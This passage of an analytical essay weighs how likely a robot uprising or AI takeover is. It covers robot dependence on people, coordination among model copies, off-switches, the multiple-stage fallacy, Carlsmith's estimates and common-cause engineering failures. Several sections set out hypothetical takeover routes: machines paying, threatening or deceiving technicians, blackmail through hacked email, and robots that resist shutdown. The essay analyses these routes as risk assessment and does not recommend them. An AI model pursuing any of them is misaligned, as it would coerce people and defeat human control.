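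The robots also need electricity, spare motors and chips, and many need a network and a data centre. They can easily plug in to recharge, but people run the power stations, and somebody has to mine the metals and make the chips. One reader quotes Lee's observation that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. A robot army that lost all human help today would probably run down within hours or days, and any survivors would have great difficulty replacing the robots they lost.

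As with RAND's requirements, machines would have to run without human maintenance to wipe people out, but perhaps not to gain control. They could keep human technicians working by paying them, threatening them or hiding what the equipment was for. People could try cutting the machines' power, but people depend on the same grid.

Ending robots' dependence on people would hardly be an accident, because robots that can repair one another would most likely be sold as a way to save on technicians. One of Lee's readers suggested banning robots with enough dexterity to do jobs that only people can do now, so that computers would "still need us to maintain them". Another thought this unnecessary if repair robots took orders only from an operator on site, who might look after up to ten of them. The reply was that inspectors could see whether a robot had human-level dexterity but could not easily tell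 whether it had a wireless connection, and that there would be strong economic incentives to break any such rule.

### Coordination between copies

An uprising, by definition, requires many machines to coordinate. Perri 6 thought that purely rational agents would find collective action hard. The usual reason is the free-rider problem, in which each member is tempted to leave the work to the others because everyone benefits whether or not they contribute.

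Suppose there are 100 robots that each care only about themselves. A robot that joins a revolt loses 1 unit and produces 5 units of benefit, which all 100 share equally. (The numbers are invented.) It gets back only 0.05 units from its own contribution, so it stays out. Every other robot reasons the same way and no revolt happens, although each would have been 4 units better off if all had joined.

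If each robot cares about the total instead of its own share, every robot joins, because joining uses up 1 and adds 5. Robots that run copies of one model might all care about the total, because training could give them the same aim. Even selfish copies might cooperate. If two copies face the same choice with the same information, each can expect the other to decide as it does. The only realistic outcomes are then that both join or both stay out, and both do better if they join.

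Neither result is guaranteed. If the aim refers to the robot itself, as in "keep my own battery charged", two copies of the same software will compete for one charger. Copies also have different camera views, memories and owners, so they may not face the same choice. If a hospital instructs a robot to protect its own patients, that robot could come into conflict with an identical robot elsewhere. Perri 6's objection still holds in these cases, but it no longer applies to rational machines in general.

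Agents that want to cooperate may still do it badly. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) quotes an earlier finding from PARTNR, a benchmark for agents that plan and work together, that leading models coordinated poorly, lost track of tasks and failed to recover from errors. This is evidence about the models' skill rather than their motives, and it predates the models that now lead the rankings. XDOF and Artificial Analysis measured progress, but they gave each model one robot to control, so their results don't show that teams have improved at the same rate.

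Companies are trying to fix this weakness too. The DeepMind planning model that Hansen and Xu describe lets robots of different kinds pass work to one another. In 2014 Brooks wrote approvingly of "cloud robotics", in which whatever one robot learns quickly becomes useful to all. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes DeepMind's ambition as one AI brain for every robot. Several companies' machines can also use the same general model. Rivière and Denain report that the robot maker Figure has connected its machines to OpenAI's models, and that Elon Musk has said the language model Grok will coordinate Tesla's humanoids.

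A central planner removes the free-rider problem because one system instructs all the robots, so they don't need to agree among themselves. The planner might still coordinate them badly, but a company that put one model in charge of a thousand robots would consider that arrangement efficient rather than a design error.

### Off-switches and surprise

A robot with no off-switch would clearly be badly engineered. An uprising by definition involves machines that people can't stop, but this could happen even if the machines had off-switches, because the switches could be of little use.

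Legs are an example, since a walking robot falls when it loses power. Holson prefers "centaur" robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base, because they are easier to make safe. Brooks, who won't go within three feet of a humanoid, also expects the useful robots of the future to have wheels. Investors like the human shape because it suggests that a robot could do any human job. A company that chooses legs for this reason knowingly weakens the simplest safeguard, which is cutting the power.

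Holson thinks the industry's plan is to make robots so valuable that society accepts the danger, as it does with cars. This kind of commercial pressure could weaken other safeguards too. Figure's former head of product safety claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him after he tried to introduce strict safety guidelines. The company denies the allegations and says it fired him for poor performance. Whether or not his claims are true, safeguards can weaken through trade-offs that managers knowingly accept, as well as through oversights.

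The seventh condition, surprise, depends on whether people would notice an AI preparing for war, not on a feature of the machines. Lee argues that they would, even if the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. It would need a permit to build a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would have to recruit skilled staff, who would work out what they were making and might report it. To use a remote island, it would first need to build a port and an airport, and deliveries there would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but a global war needs heavier equipment.

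This is a good argument against a secret robot army, at least while factories need human workers and permits. It is much weaker for robots that customers have already bought, because nobody would have to build those in secret. A defect in their aims would have to go unnoticed, but people can overlook a defect that nobody is concealing. At the moment, though, there are few capable robots that such a defect could affect.

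Robots' abilities have surprised experts. They met Holson's challenges much sooner than he expected. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that OpenAI released the first Astra model in September with demonstrations of office work and 3D modelling. The following week, an employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and after five iterations it had produced a strikingly good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. People noticed within days and talked about it widely, which supports Singer's view that they would see intelligent robots coming, but they found out what the model could do only after it was on sale.

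Surprise also isn't strictly necessary, because it helps the machines only if people would have acted on a warning. One of Lee's readers was sure that they would, and expected humanity to unite as soon as anyone got "a whiff" of a hostile AI. Another quoted a science-fiction account of a "quiet war" in which machines take over gradually and people are too comfortable to resist. Neither comment is evidence, but the second illustrates how people could see a gradual takeover happening and still not oppose it.

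### Acting through people and computers

The sceptics who raise doubts about hands and batteries assume that an AI would need robot bodies, but Lee's readers doubted this. One wrote that an AI could earn money from remote work and use it to hire people in cities it would never visit, or it could break into someone's email and blackmail them. Another pointed to warehouses where a machine directs staff to pick and pack items, and to map services that could send thousands of drivers the wrong way. Lee could not see how an AI could take over the world with traffic jams and swarms of toy drones, and the reader conceded that these would probably not lead to robot soldiers and concentration camps.

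An AI takeover carried out only through people and computers would hardly be a robot uprising, and the failings of robots would offer little protection against it. But the two are becoming harder to separate. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any internet-connected robot as a tool, as they already use software. For now, agents are slow to issue each command, the connection adds delay, and this kind of control may be less reliable than established robotic systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. Robot makers routinely supply such controllers.

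Lee proposes keeping AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure, instead of trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. He accepts that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do this. One reader objected that keeping AI out of the physical world would sacrifice a great deal of productivity. That lost productivity is a reason to expect people to connect these systems deliberately, one useful application at a time.

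## How to multiply the probabilities of several conditions

The sceptics got their figure of 1 in 10,000 by multiplying four separate 10% chances. Multiplying gives the chance that several errors all happen only if each number is the chance of that error given that the earlier ones have happened.

### The chain rule

For three events, the rule given earlier for two becomes

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

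and a fourth event would add one more factor, its probability given the first three. This is the chain rule, and it is true of any events, taken in any order. Each condition gets the probability it would have in a world where the conditions before it already hold.

Multiplying P(A) × P(B) × P(C) is reliable only if the conditions are independent. Otherwise, the product can be too high or too low. Singer, for example, expected people to push back as robots became more intelligent. If an early sign of a dangerous aim prompted engineers to test every off-switch, a dangerous aim would make a broken off-switch less likely, so the product would be too high. The product is too low when one condition makes the others more likely.

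### A worked example

Suppose that the AI model running a fleet of robots has a 10% chance of acquiring a wrong goal, one that gives no weight to people's safety. An uprising would also require the robots to hide what they are doing, resist being switched off and work together against people. If the model has the wrong goal, each of these has a 50% chance, because such a goal may give a machine reasons to do all three. Without the wrong goal, each has a 5% chance of arising from some other fault. (All the numbers are invented.)

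An engineer who studied one of the three conditions separately would find that its chance was

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095,

or 9.5%. If the engineer then treated all four conditions as independent, the chance of an uprising would come to

0.1 × 0.095 × 0.095 × 0.095 ≈ 0.000086,

which is about 0.009%, or 1 in 12,000. Now suppose that the three conditions are independent of one another once we know that the goal is wrong. The chain rule then gives

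0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125,

which is 1.25%, or 1 in 80. The true figure is about 146 times higher, although the engineer got every separate probability right.

The same numbers show how one condition can be evidence for the next. If inspectors know nothing about the goal but discover that the robots have been hiding their activities, the chance that the goal is wrong rises from 10% to about 53%, and the chance that the robots will also resist being switched off rises from 9.5% to about 29%. If the robots do resist, the chance that they will work together against people rises to about 46%, compared with 9.5% before either discovery.

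The size of the correction depends on how strongly the conditions are connected. If the wrong goal raised the chance of each of the others from 5% to 10%, the true figure would be 0.01%, only six times the result of plain multiplication. Although a sceptic could fairly call 1.25% improbable, few people would board an aircraft with a 1-in-80 chance of crashing, and a regulator would treat that risk very differently from one of 1 in 12,000.

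### The multiple-stage fallacy

The standard example of a staged estimate gone wrong is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump would have to survive: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and multiplying six halves gives 1 in 64, or a little under 2%.

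By late March 2016, Trump had survived the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of surviving the remaining two, but prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put it at about 75%. Trump later won the nomination.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought Silver had made a common mistake. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he describes how people make an event look improbable by listing the stages that lead to it, giving each a probability and multiplying. He finds three faults in the usual estimate of this kind.

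The most important error is failing to use conditional probabilities. Someone judging the fifth stage should imagine a world in which Trump has already won four times and ask what that world must be like. Yudkowsky thinks this is hard even for people who know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes our minds much less than experiencing one. For example, in a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver writes that *if* Trump made it that far, the party would go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating him. Silver states the condition, but a party that had already failed to stop Trump several times was probably weaker than he had believed, and a 50% chance that it would succeed next time doesn't seem to allow for that.

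People also overlook alternative routes to an event, so they multiply in the probabilities of stages that it could have skipped. Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had expected in the sixth.

The remaining fault is a preference for middling probabilities. Few people like to say that something is 99% likely, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. But if an event is 90% likely and someone splits it into ten equally likely stages, each stage needs a conditional probability of about 99%. A cautious person who gave each stage 80% would get 11% for the event. Adding stages therefore tends to lower the answer, and Yudkowsky warns that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to add more.

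Silver himself gave a different explanation, blaming the lack of a statistical model, as Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. His team had turned "subjective odds" into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. Silver still considered 10% or 15% "entirely appropriate", though he thought 2% or 5% was too low, according to *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the forum MetaFilter.

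Sam Wang, a neuroscientist who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, was unconvinced by this kind of revision. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, remarks that 10–12%, another of Silver's revised figures, was high enough to reduce embarrassment and low enough to keep credibility. He thought the polls had long pointed clearly to Trump and that Silver had gone beyond them. If so, using the data better might have corrected the forecast, whether or not it had stages.

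Trump's victory alone can't prove the 2% estimate was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, because by then everyone knew the first four stages were over.

### Whether dividing an event into stages is a mistake

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death would eventually be revived. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had explained this in a footnote. For instance, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of his cryonics company were obviously connected, so he had estimated the chance that the company would fail if society survived.

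Kaufman had also considered reviving the frozen body directly instead of scanning the brain and running it on a computer, but he thought the chance of success was below 0.1%. He admitted that his first version had suffered from middling probabilities, because its "other" categories added up to a 75% chance of failure, and he corrected this in a later version. He was not a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

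Kaufman agreed that it is very hard to imagine having seen several unlikely things happen. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used Kaufman's cryonics estimate to show why. The commenter estimated that Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later failures less likely. Checking about 30 probabilities against every such explanation is daunting.

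Kaufman still defends the method. Businesses often divide the path to a sale into steps, estimate what share of people will get through each one, and multiply. He says this works much better than guessing the final number directly. Another commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting competition, who recalled that the top forecasters used stages "all the time".

These are reasonable points, and they count against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in this way. The chain rule is a theorem, so any mistakes come from the numbers people put into it or the stages they treat as necessary. Several commenters therefore disliked the word "fallacy", which lets a critic dismiss an estimate for having stages without finding anything wrong with them. But the conditional probabilities for a robot uprising have to come from judgement. Nobody can count how often robots with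 a wrong goal have resisted being switched off during an uprising, in the way that a business can count how many visitors reach each step towards a sale.

People also make the opposite mistake. They often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. This is the conjunction fallacy, and a film about a robot revolt is likely to encourage it. An audience that has watched machines become intelligent, seize weapons and outwit an army may forget that all of those things have to happen. Listing the stages helps correct this mistake, so the sceptics are right to ask for it.

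The sceptics' argument as reconstructed here is still more open to objection than Kaufman's, because he could reply that his probabilities were conditional. A sceptic who estimates the probability of each design error separately and assumes that the errors are independent can't make that reply.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The estimates that follow are for AI takeover in general, which might not involve robots. A robot uprising could also be smaller than a takeover, if people lost control of many machines in one region but kept it elsewhere. We therefore can't use the estimates to judge how likely an uprising is, but they do show what happens when careful people try to multiply conditional probabilities for this kind of event.

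The most detailed calculation is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asks whether a certain kind of AI system will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. These systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

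| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
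| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The takeover is complete at the fifth premise, so its estimated probability is 5.4%. The takeover would count as accidental, since Carlsmith is concerned with systems that seek power because of problems with their objectives, without anyone intending it.

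Like most of the sceptics' conditions, the first two premises do not involve mistakes. Carlsmith gives the premise about difficulty only 40% because he expects testing to reveal many problems in advance and thinks companies will have reasons not to use a system they can't trust. He also thinks people might respond well to early warnings, which is part of why he gives the trillion-dollar premise no more than 65%.

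The fifth premise shows how much conditioning matters. On Carlsmith's numbers, the chance of disempowerment by this route is about 5% when viewed from 2021, but 40% once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying by 5% instead of 40% at that step would make the final answer about eight times too low.

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Even in the original report he treated the result as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. He also acknowledged the dangers that Yudkowsky describes. As a partial check, he restated the argument with fewer premises and again got about 5%, but he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the two versions, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of stages made no difference.

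### Soares's criticism

Nate Soares of MIRI thought Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects how Carlsmith divided up the question.

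Soares's own probabilities for a three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then tried all six premises and got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he was prone to the same bias. The drop is also useful evidence about the size of the bias. It was eight percentage points, while the gap between him and Carlsmith on the three-premise version was about 72. Most of their disagreement is evidently about AI, including how hard it is to give a system safe aims and how well people would respond to a warning. Soares says the difference is too stark to be only about method.

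Soares also shows that multiplication can make survival look improbable. Suppose that humanity's survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture that takes the danger seriously. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Soares offers these numbers as an illustration, not as his own view. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three conditions, since competent researchers might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. His objection is right, and it applies equally to any sceptic's list of conditions for an uprising.

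Carlsmith's broader answer is that some events do consist of many separate parts. He imagines a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, where it would be correct to multiply the chances more or less independently. The parts of other events share a cause, and a good argument makes that cause a separate premise. If Trump's skill as a campaigner would carry him through all six stages, a forecaster should estimate the chance that he is that skilful, and then his chance of winning if he is and if he isn't. The worked example above makes the wrong goal a separate premise in the same way.

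Carlsmith accepted that some of his premises might be more closely connected than he had allowed. He was considering raising his probability of human disempowerment given a trillion dollars of damage. But he saw little direct connection between how hard the technical problem is and either how soon powerful AI arrives or how well society responds. How strongly conditions are connected has to be argued separately for each pair.

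### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's estimate

A similar argument broke out over a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He thought that five things might prevent this, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the others had failed:

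- a 10% chance that people never build superintelligent agents;
- a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough;
- a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods succeed if ordinary training doesn't;
- a 60% chance that near-disasters lead people to shut the systems down;
- a 20% chance that the AI could not defeat humanity anyway.

For the catastrophe to happen, all five have to fail, so its probability is

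0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6%. He did not find this reassuring. He described himself as a rosy optimist by the standards of people who study the subject, and still thought that readers were likelier to die this way than in a car accident.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate suffers from all three parts of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had expected this objection and wrote, in a passage Harms quotes, that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other safeguards, and that people also go wrong by forgetting to multiply. He thought his case differed from Silver's because a candidate who survives the first few stages will very likely survive the rest, whereas an AI that gets past several safeguards might still be stopped by the next.

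Harms grants that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but doubts that it's enough to state that each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. He objects to taking "the outside view on each step", which means falling back on general uncertainty instead of working out what the imagined world would be like. As an example, he supposes that humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Someone who gives each year a 99% chance of survival, to avoid overconfidence, implies a 63% chance that everyone dies within the century. He also lists routes to disaster that the five safeguards don't cover, such as deliberate misuse, though Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate, higher probability of about 8%.

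The second of the two 70% figures applies only if ordinary training has failed to make AI safe. That failure would be some evidence that the problem is hard, so the more sophisticated methods would probably be less likely to work than they seem today. If their chance of success fell from 70% to a hypothetical 40%, the final estimate would double to about 5.2%. Bentham's Bulldog may already have taken this into account, but a reader can't tell from the number alone. His separate figures at least allow this kind of check, which a single figure for the whole event would not.

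### Christiano's warning

Recent warnings have been much more urgent. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. In the definition that *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes from him, AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but he hopes it is lower because governments might slow development down. He told the audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident".

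A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. She reports that he had changed his view partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

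Comparing these figures directly is misleading because they cover different periods and slightly different events. The chain rule allows a fairer comparison by separating the chance of building very powerful AI from the chance of catastrophe once people can build it. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, Christiano's full-speed figures imply a conditional probability of more than 30%. Leaving out the corresponding first step gives about 3% for Bentham's Bulldog and about 90% for Soares. Carlsmith's original numbers give about 8%, counting only disempowerment by 2070. So even people who agree that very powerful AI is coming can disagree by a factor of thirty about the chance of catastrophe, and multiplying the probabilities correctly won't resolve that disagreement.

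## Whether engineering errors are independent of one another

Engineers often have to decide whether failures are independent. When one part isn't reliable enough, they add a second or third that does the same job, so that the system fails only if all of them fail. Brooks explained on Robohub that a Roomba uses this kind of redundancy to avoid falling down stairs. Multiplying the parts' failure rates gives a very small number, as does multiplying the chances of the design errors that sceptics say an uprising would require. Engineers have compared such numbers with actual failures for about fifty years, and they have learned to distrust them.

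### Redundancy and common-cause failure

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian university NTNU, gives the example of two sensors that should warn of high pressure in an industrial plant. Either sensor can break down by itself, but both can also fail together, because solids can block the opening through which they both measure the pressure, or because someone may have calibrated both of them wrongly. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts or safeguards fail for one shared reason.

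The shared reason has two elements, a root cause, such as a mistake in the calibration instructions, and a coupling factor, which is whatever the parts have in common that exposes them all to that cause. Rausand and Lundteigen's examples of coupling factors include the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. Engineers can therefore prevent a common-cause failure by removing its root cause or by reducing what the parts have in common, for instance by keeping them apart or using different software in each.

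Redundancy is most effective against wear. Two identical bearings will probably wear out at different times, so one can take over when the other fails. But a mistake in a program is in every copy from the start. A team led by David Eckhardt of NASA warns in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that, for this reason, the success of redundant hardware does not automatically carry over to software. The sceptics' argument is about design errors, which are more like the mistake in the program than the worn bearing.

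### The beta-factor model

In 1975 K. N. Fleming introduced a simple way to include common causes in the calculation, and Rausand and Lundteigen think it is perhaps still the most widely used. In this beta-factor model, a share β of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables all the parts together. The remaining failures are independent. If there are *n* parts and each fails with probability *q*, then

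P(all *n* fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

Suppose that a Roomba has three stair detectors and that each misses a stair 1 time in 100. (The numbers are invented.) If the misses are independent, all three detectors miss the same stair 1 time in a million. Now suppose that β is 0.1, so that a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as dust that has settled on all three. The chance that all three miss is then

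0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. This is a thousand times higher than the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the dust. Adding seven more detectors would make almost no difference, because the dust would cover those too. The three detectors are still ten times safer than one, so the redundancy is worth having, but it achieves far less than the multiplication promised.

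The result depends heavily on β. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist that gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. With β at 1%, the Roomba would miss a stair about 1 time in 10,000, which is still a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were independent. An older checklist, from 1987, gives values from about 0.1% for the best systems to 30% for the worst, and gives the most weight to operating procedures. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the IEC checklist's scores look arbitrary and that nobody has explained them.

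The model is also crude. It assumes that a shared cause always disables every part, although dust might cover only two of the detectors. It was also meant for parts that do the same job, whereas the sceptics list errors of different kinds. Still, it shows that a small amount of dependence can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Experiments are needed to determine whether people's mistakes are dependent in this way.

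### Knight and Leveson's experiment

N-version programming was based, in the 1980s, on the expectation that people who work separately would make separate mistakes. Several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that the versions would fail independently, and *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes how they tested this.

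Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. The students received the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out faults shared by several programs.

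Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further random cases and compared their results with those of another version that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million cases represented about twenty years of use. Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases.

If the failures had been independent, two or more of the 27 programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's statistical test required a score of 2.33 to reject independence with 99% confidence, and the score was 100.51.

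One of the shared mistakes was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at an end. More than one student forgot the zero case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The probability that the first failed, given that the second did, was therefore 1, as with the two smoke alarms that share a battery.

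Similar teaching does not seem to explain the result, because all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities. The student with the most experience in this kind of programming, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, so some parts of a problem may be harder than others for nearly everyone.

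About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest a further explanation for this, which is that compilers and tests may be good at catching random slips, such as a mistyped variable, but bad at catching misconceptions that many people share. If so, the errors that survive a company's testing, which are the ones that could contribute to an uprising, will be more closely connected than the errors its engineers originally made.

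### The dispute over the result

The leading supporter of N-version programming, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They objected that the programmers were students working on a class project, that the program was small and that the testing was inadequate. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own study, in which identical faults were rare across six versions of a flight-control program.

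Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA team had counted faults in the programs instead of measuring how often the programs failed together. The difference matters because two programs can fail on the same case through faults that look unrelated. In their own experiment, some of the coinciding failures came from mistakes in entirely different parts of the programs. They added that the UCLA programmers were also students, and that both programs were small by industrial standards.

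The UCLA figures also fit the idea that testing leaves shared errors behind, though the numbers are very small. Of the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted, one pair was identical. Later testing found five more faults, two of which were identical.

The best evidence against the critics came from NASA. Eckhardt's team tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one used at UCLA. The team, which included one of Avizienis's former students, also found that the failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson limited their own conclusion to the problem they had studied, but anyone who assumes that failures are independent in other programs now needs a reason for doing so.

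Redundancy still reduced failures in these experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average failure rate from about 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000, an improvement of about seventeen times. The NASA programs improved about thirtyfold. If Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundred times. Someone who knew only how reliable each program was would therefore have expected voting to help far more than it did.

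### The Boeing 737 MAX

The students made the same mistake in several programs. The errors the sceptics describe are less alike, since they include giving a machine a dangerous aim and failing to provide a working off-switch. But errors that look different can share a cause, as happened in two air crashes.

In 2011 Boeing decided to compete with a more efficient Airbus by fitting larger engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to need as little new training as possible, and Boeing promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push down the noses of two aircraft repeatedly until they crashed,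 killing 346 people.

The MCAS failure seemed to combine four separate errors. The system relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing made the software more powerful during development without properly reconsidering the danger. It assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew of the first aircraft to crash had probably never heard of it. Someone who estimated the chance of each error separately and multiplied the results might have concluded that an experienced manufacturer would almost never make all four.

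A US House of Representatives committee found that pressure over costs, deadlines and competition contributed to much of what went wrong. If Boeing had presented MCAS as new and potentially dangerous, regulators might have examined it more closely and demanded simulator training, so Boeing had a commercial reason to play it down. That made it easier to leave MCAS out of the manual, trust the pilots to cope and accept a design with one sensor. The regulator had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, who were exposed to the same pressure.

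Some of the errors do seem to have been separate. Before the first crash, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, which had nothing to do with Boeing's sales. A warning meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, apparently because of an ordinary software mistake. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but decided the fix could wait.

The beta-factor formula gives a rough idea of what such a shared cause could do to the sceptics' figure. Suppose that each of their four errors still has a 10% chance, but that a tenth of this comes from one cause, such as a race to sell robots first, which produces all four errors. The chance of all four is then

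0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)⁴ ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. This probably exaggerates the effect, because even a reckless company would be unlikely to make every possible error. With β at 1%, the answer would be about 1 in 900. Nobody has measured β for this kind of error, so the sceptics cannot rule out the higher figure and their critics cannot establish it.

### Why layered safeguards still work

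Flying is nevertheless very safe. In 2024 the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that about one airline passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. So an industry can make disasters very rare even when its errors are partly dependent, and a sceptic could reasonably hope that robot makers will do the same.

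Airlines and manufacturers achieved this without assuming that failures are independent. As Knight and Leveson explain, the US aviation regulator requires critical systems to be so reliable that nobody expects a failure in the lifetime of a whole fleet, which in practice means no more than one failure in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such extreme levels of reliability. Engineers therefore have to search for shared causes of failure and design them out. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one pattern of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

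Designers can also use disagreement between programs as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two different programs to control the movable surfaces on its wings. If their results differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures that let them land safely. Swedish railways also used two programs around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right. But both needed a safe state to fall back on, and stopping may not be safe for a walking robot or a taxi on an overpass.

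Aviation has become safe partly by learning from disasters, as when regulators grounded the 737 MAX around the world until Boeing had redesigned MCAS. People could learn from small robot accidents in the same way, but they would have much less opportunity to learn from an uprising, which by definition they could not stop.

### Errors that AI models share

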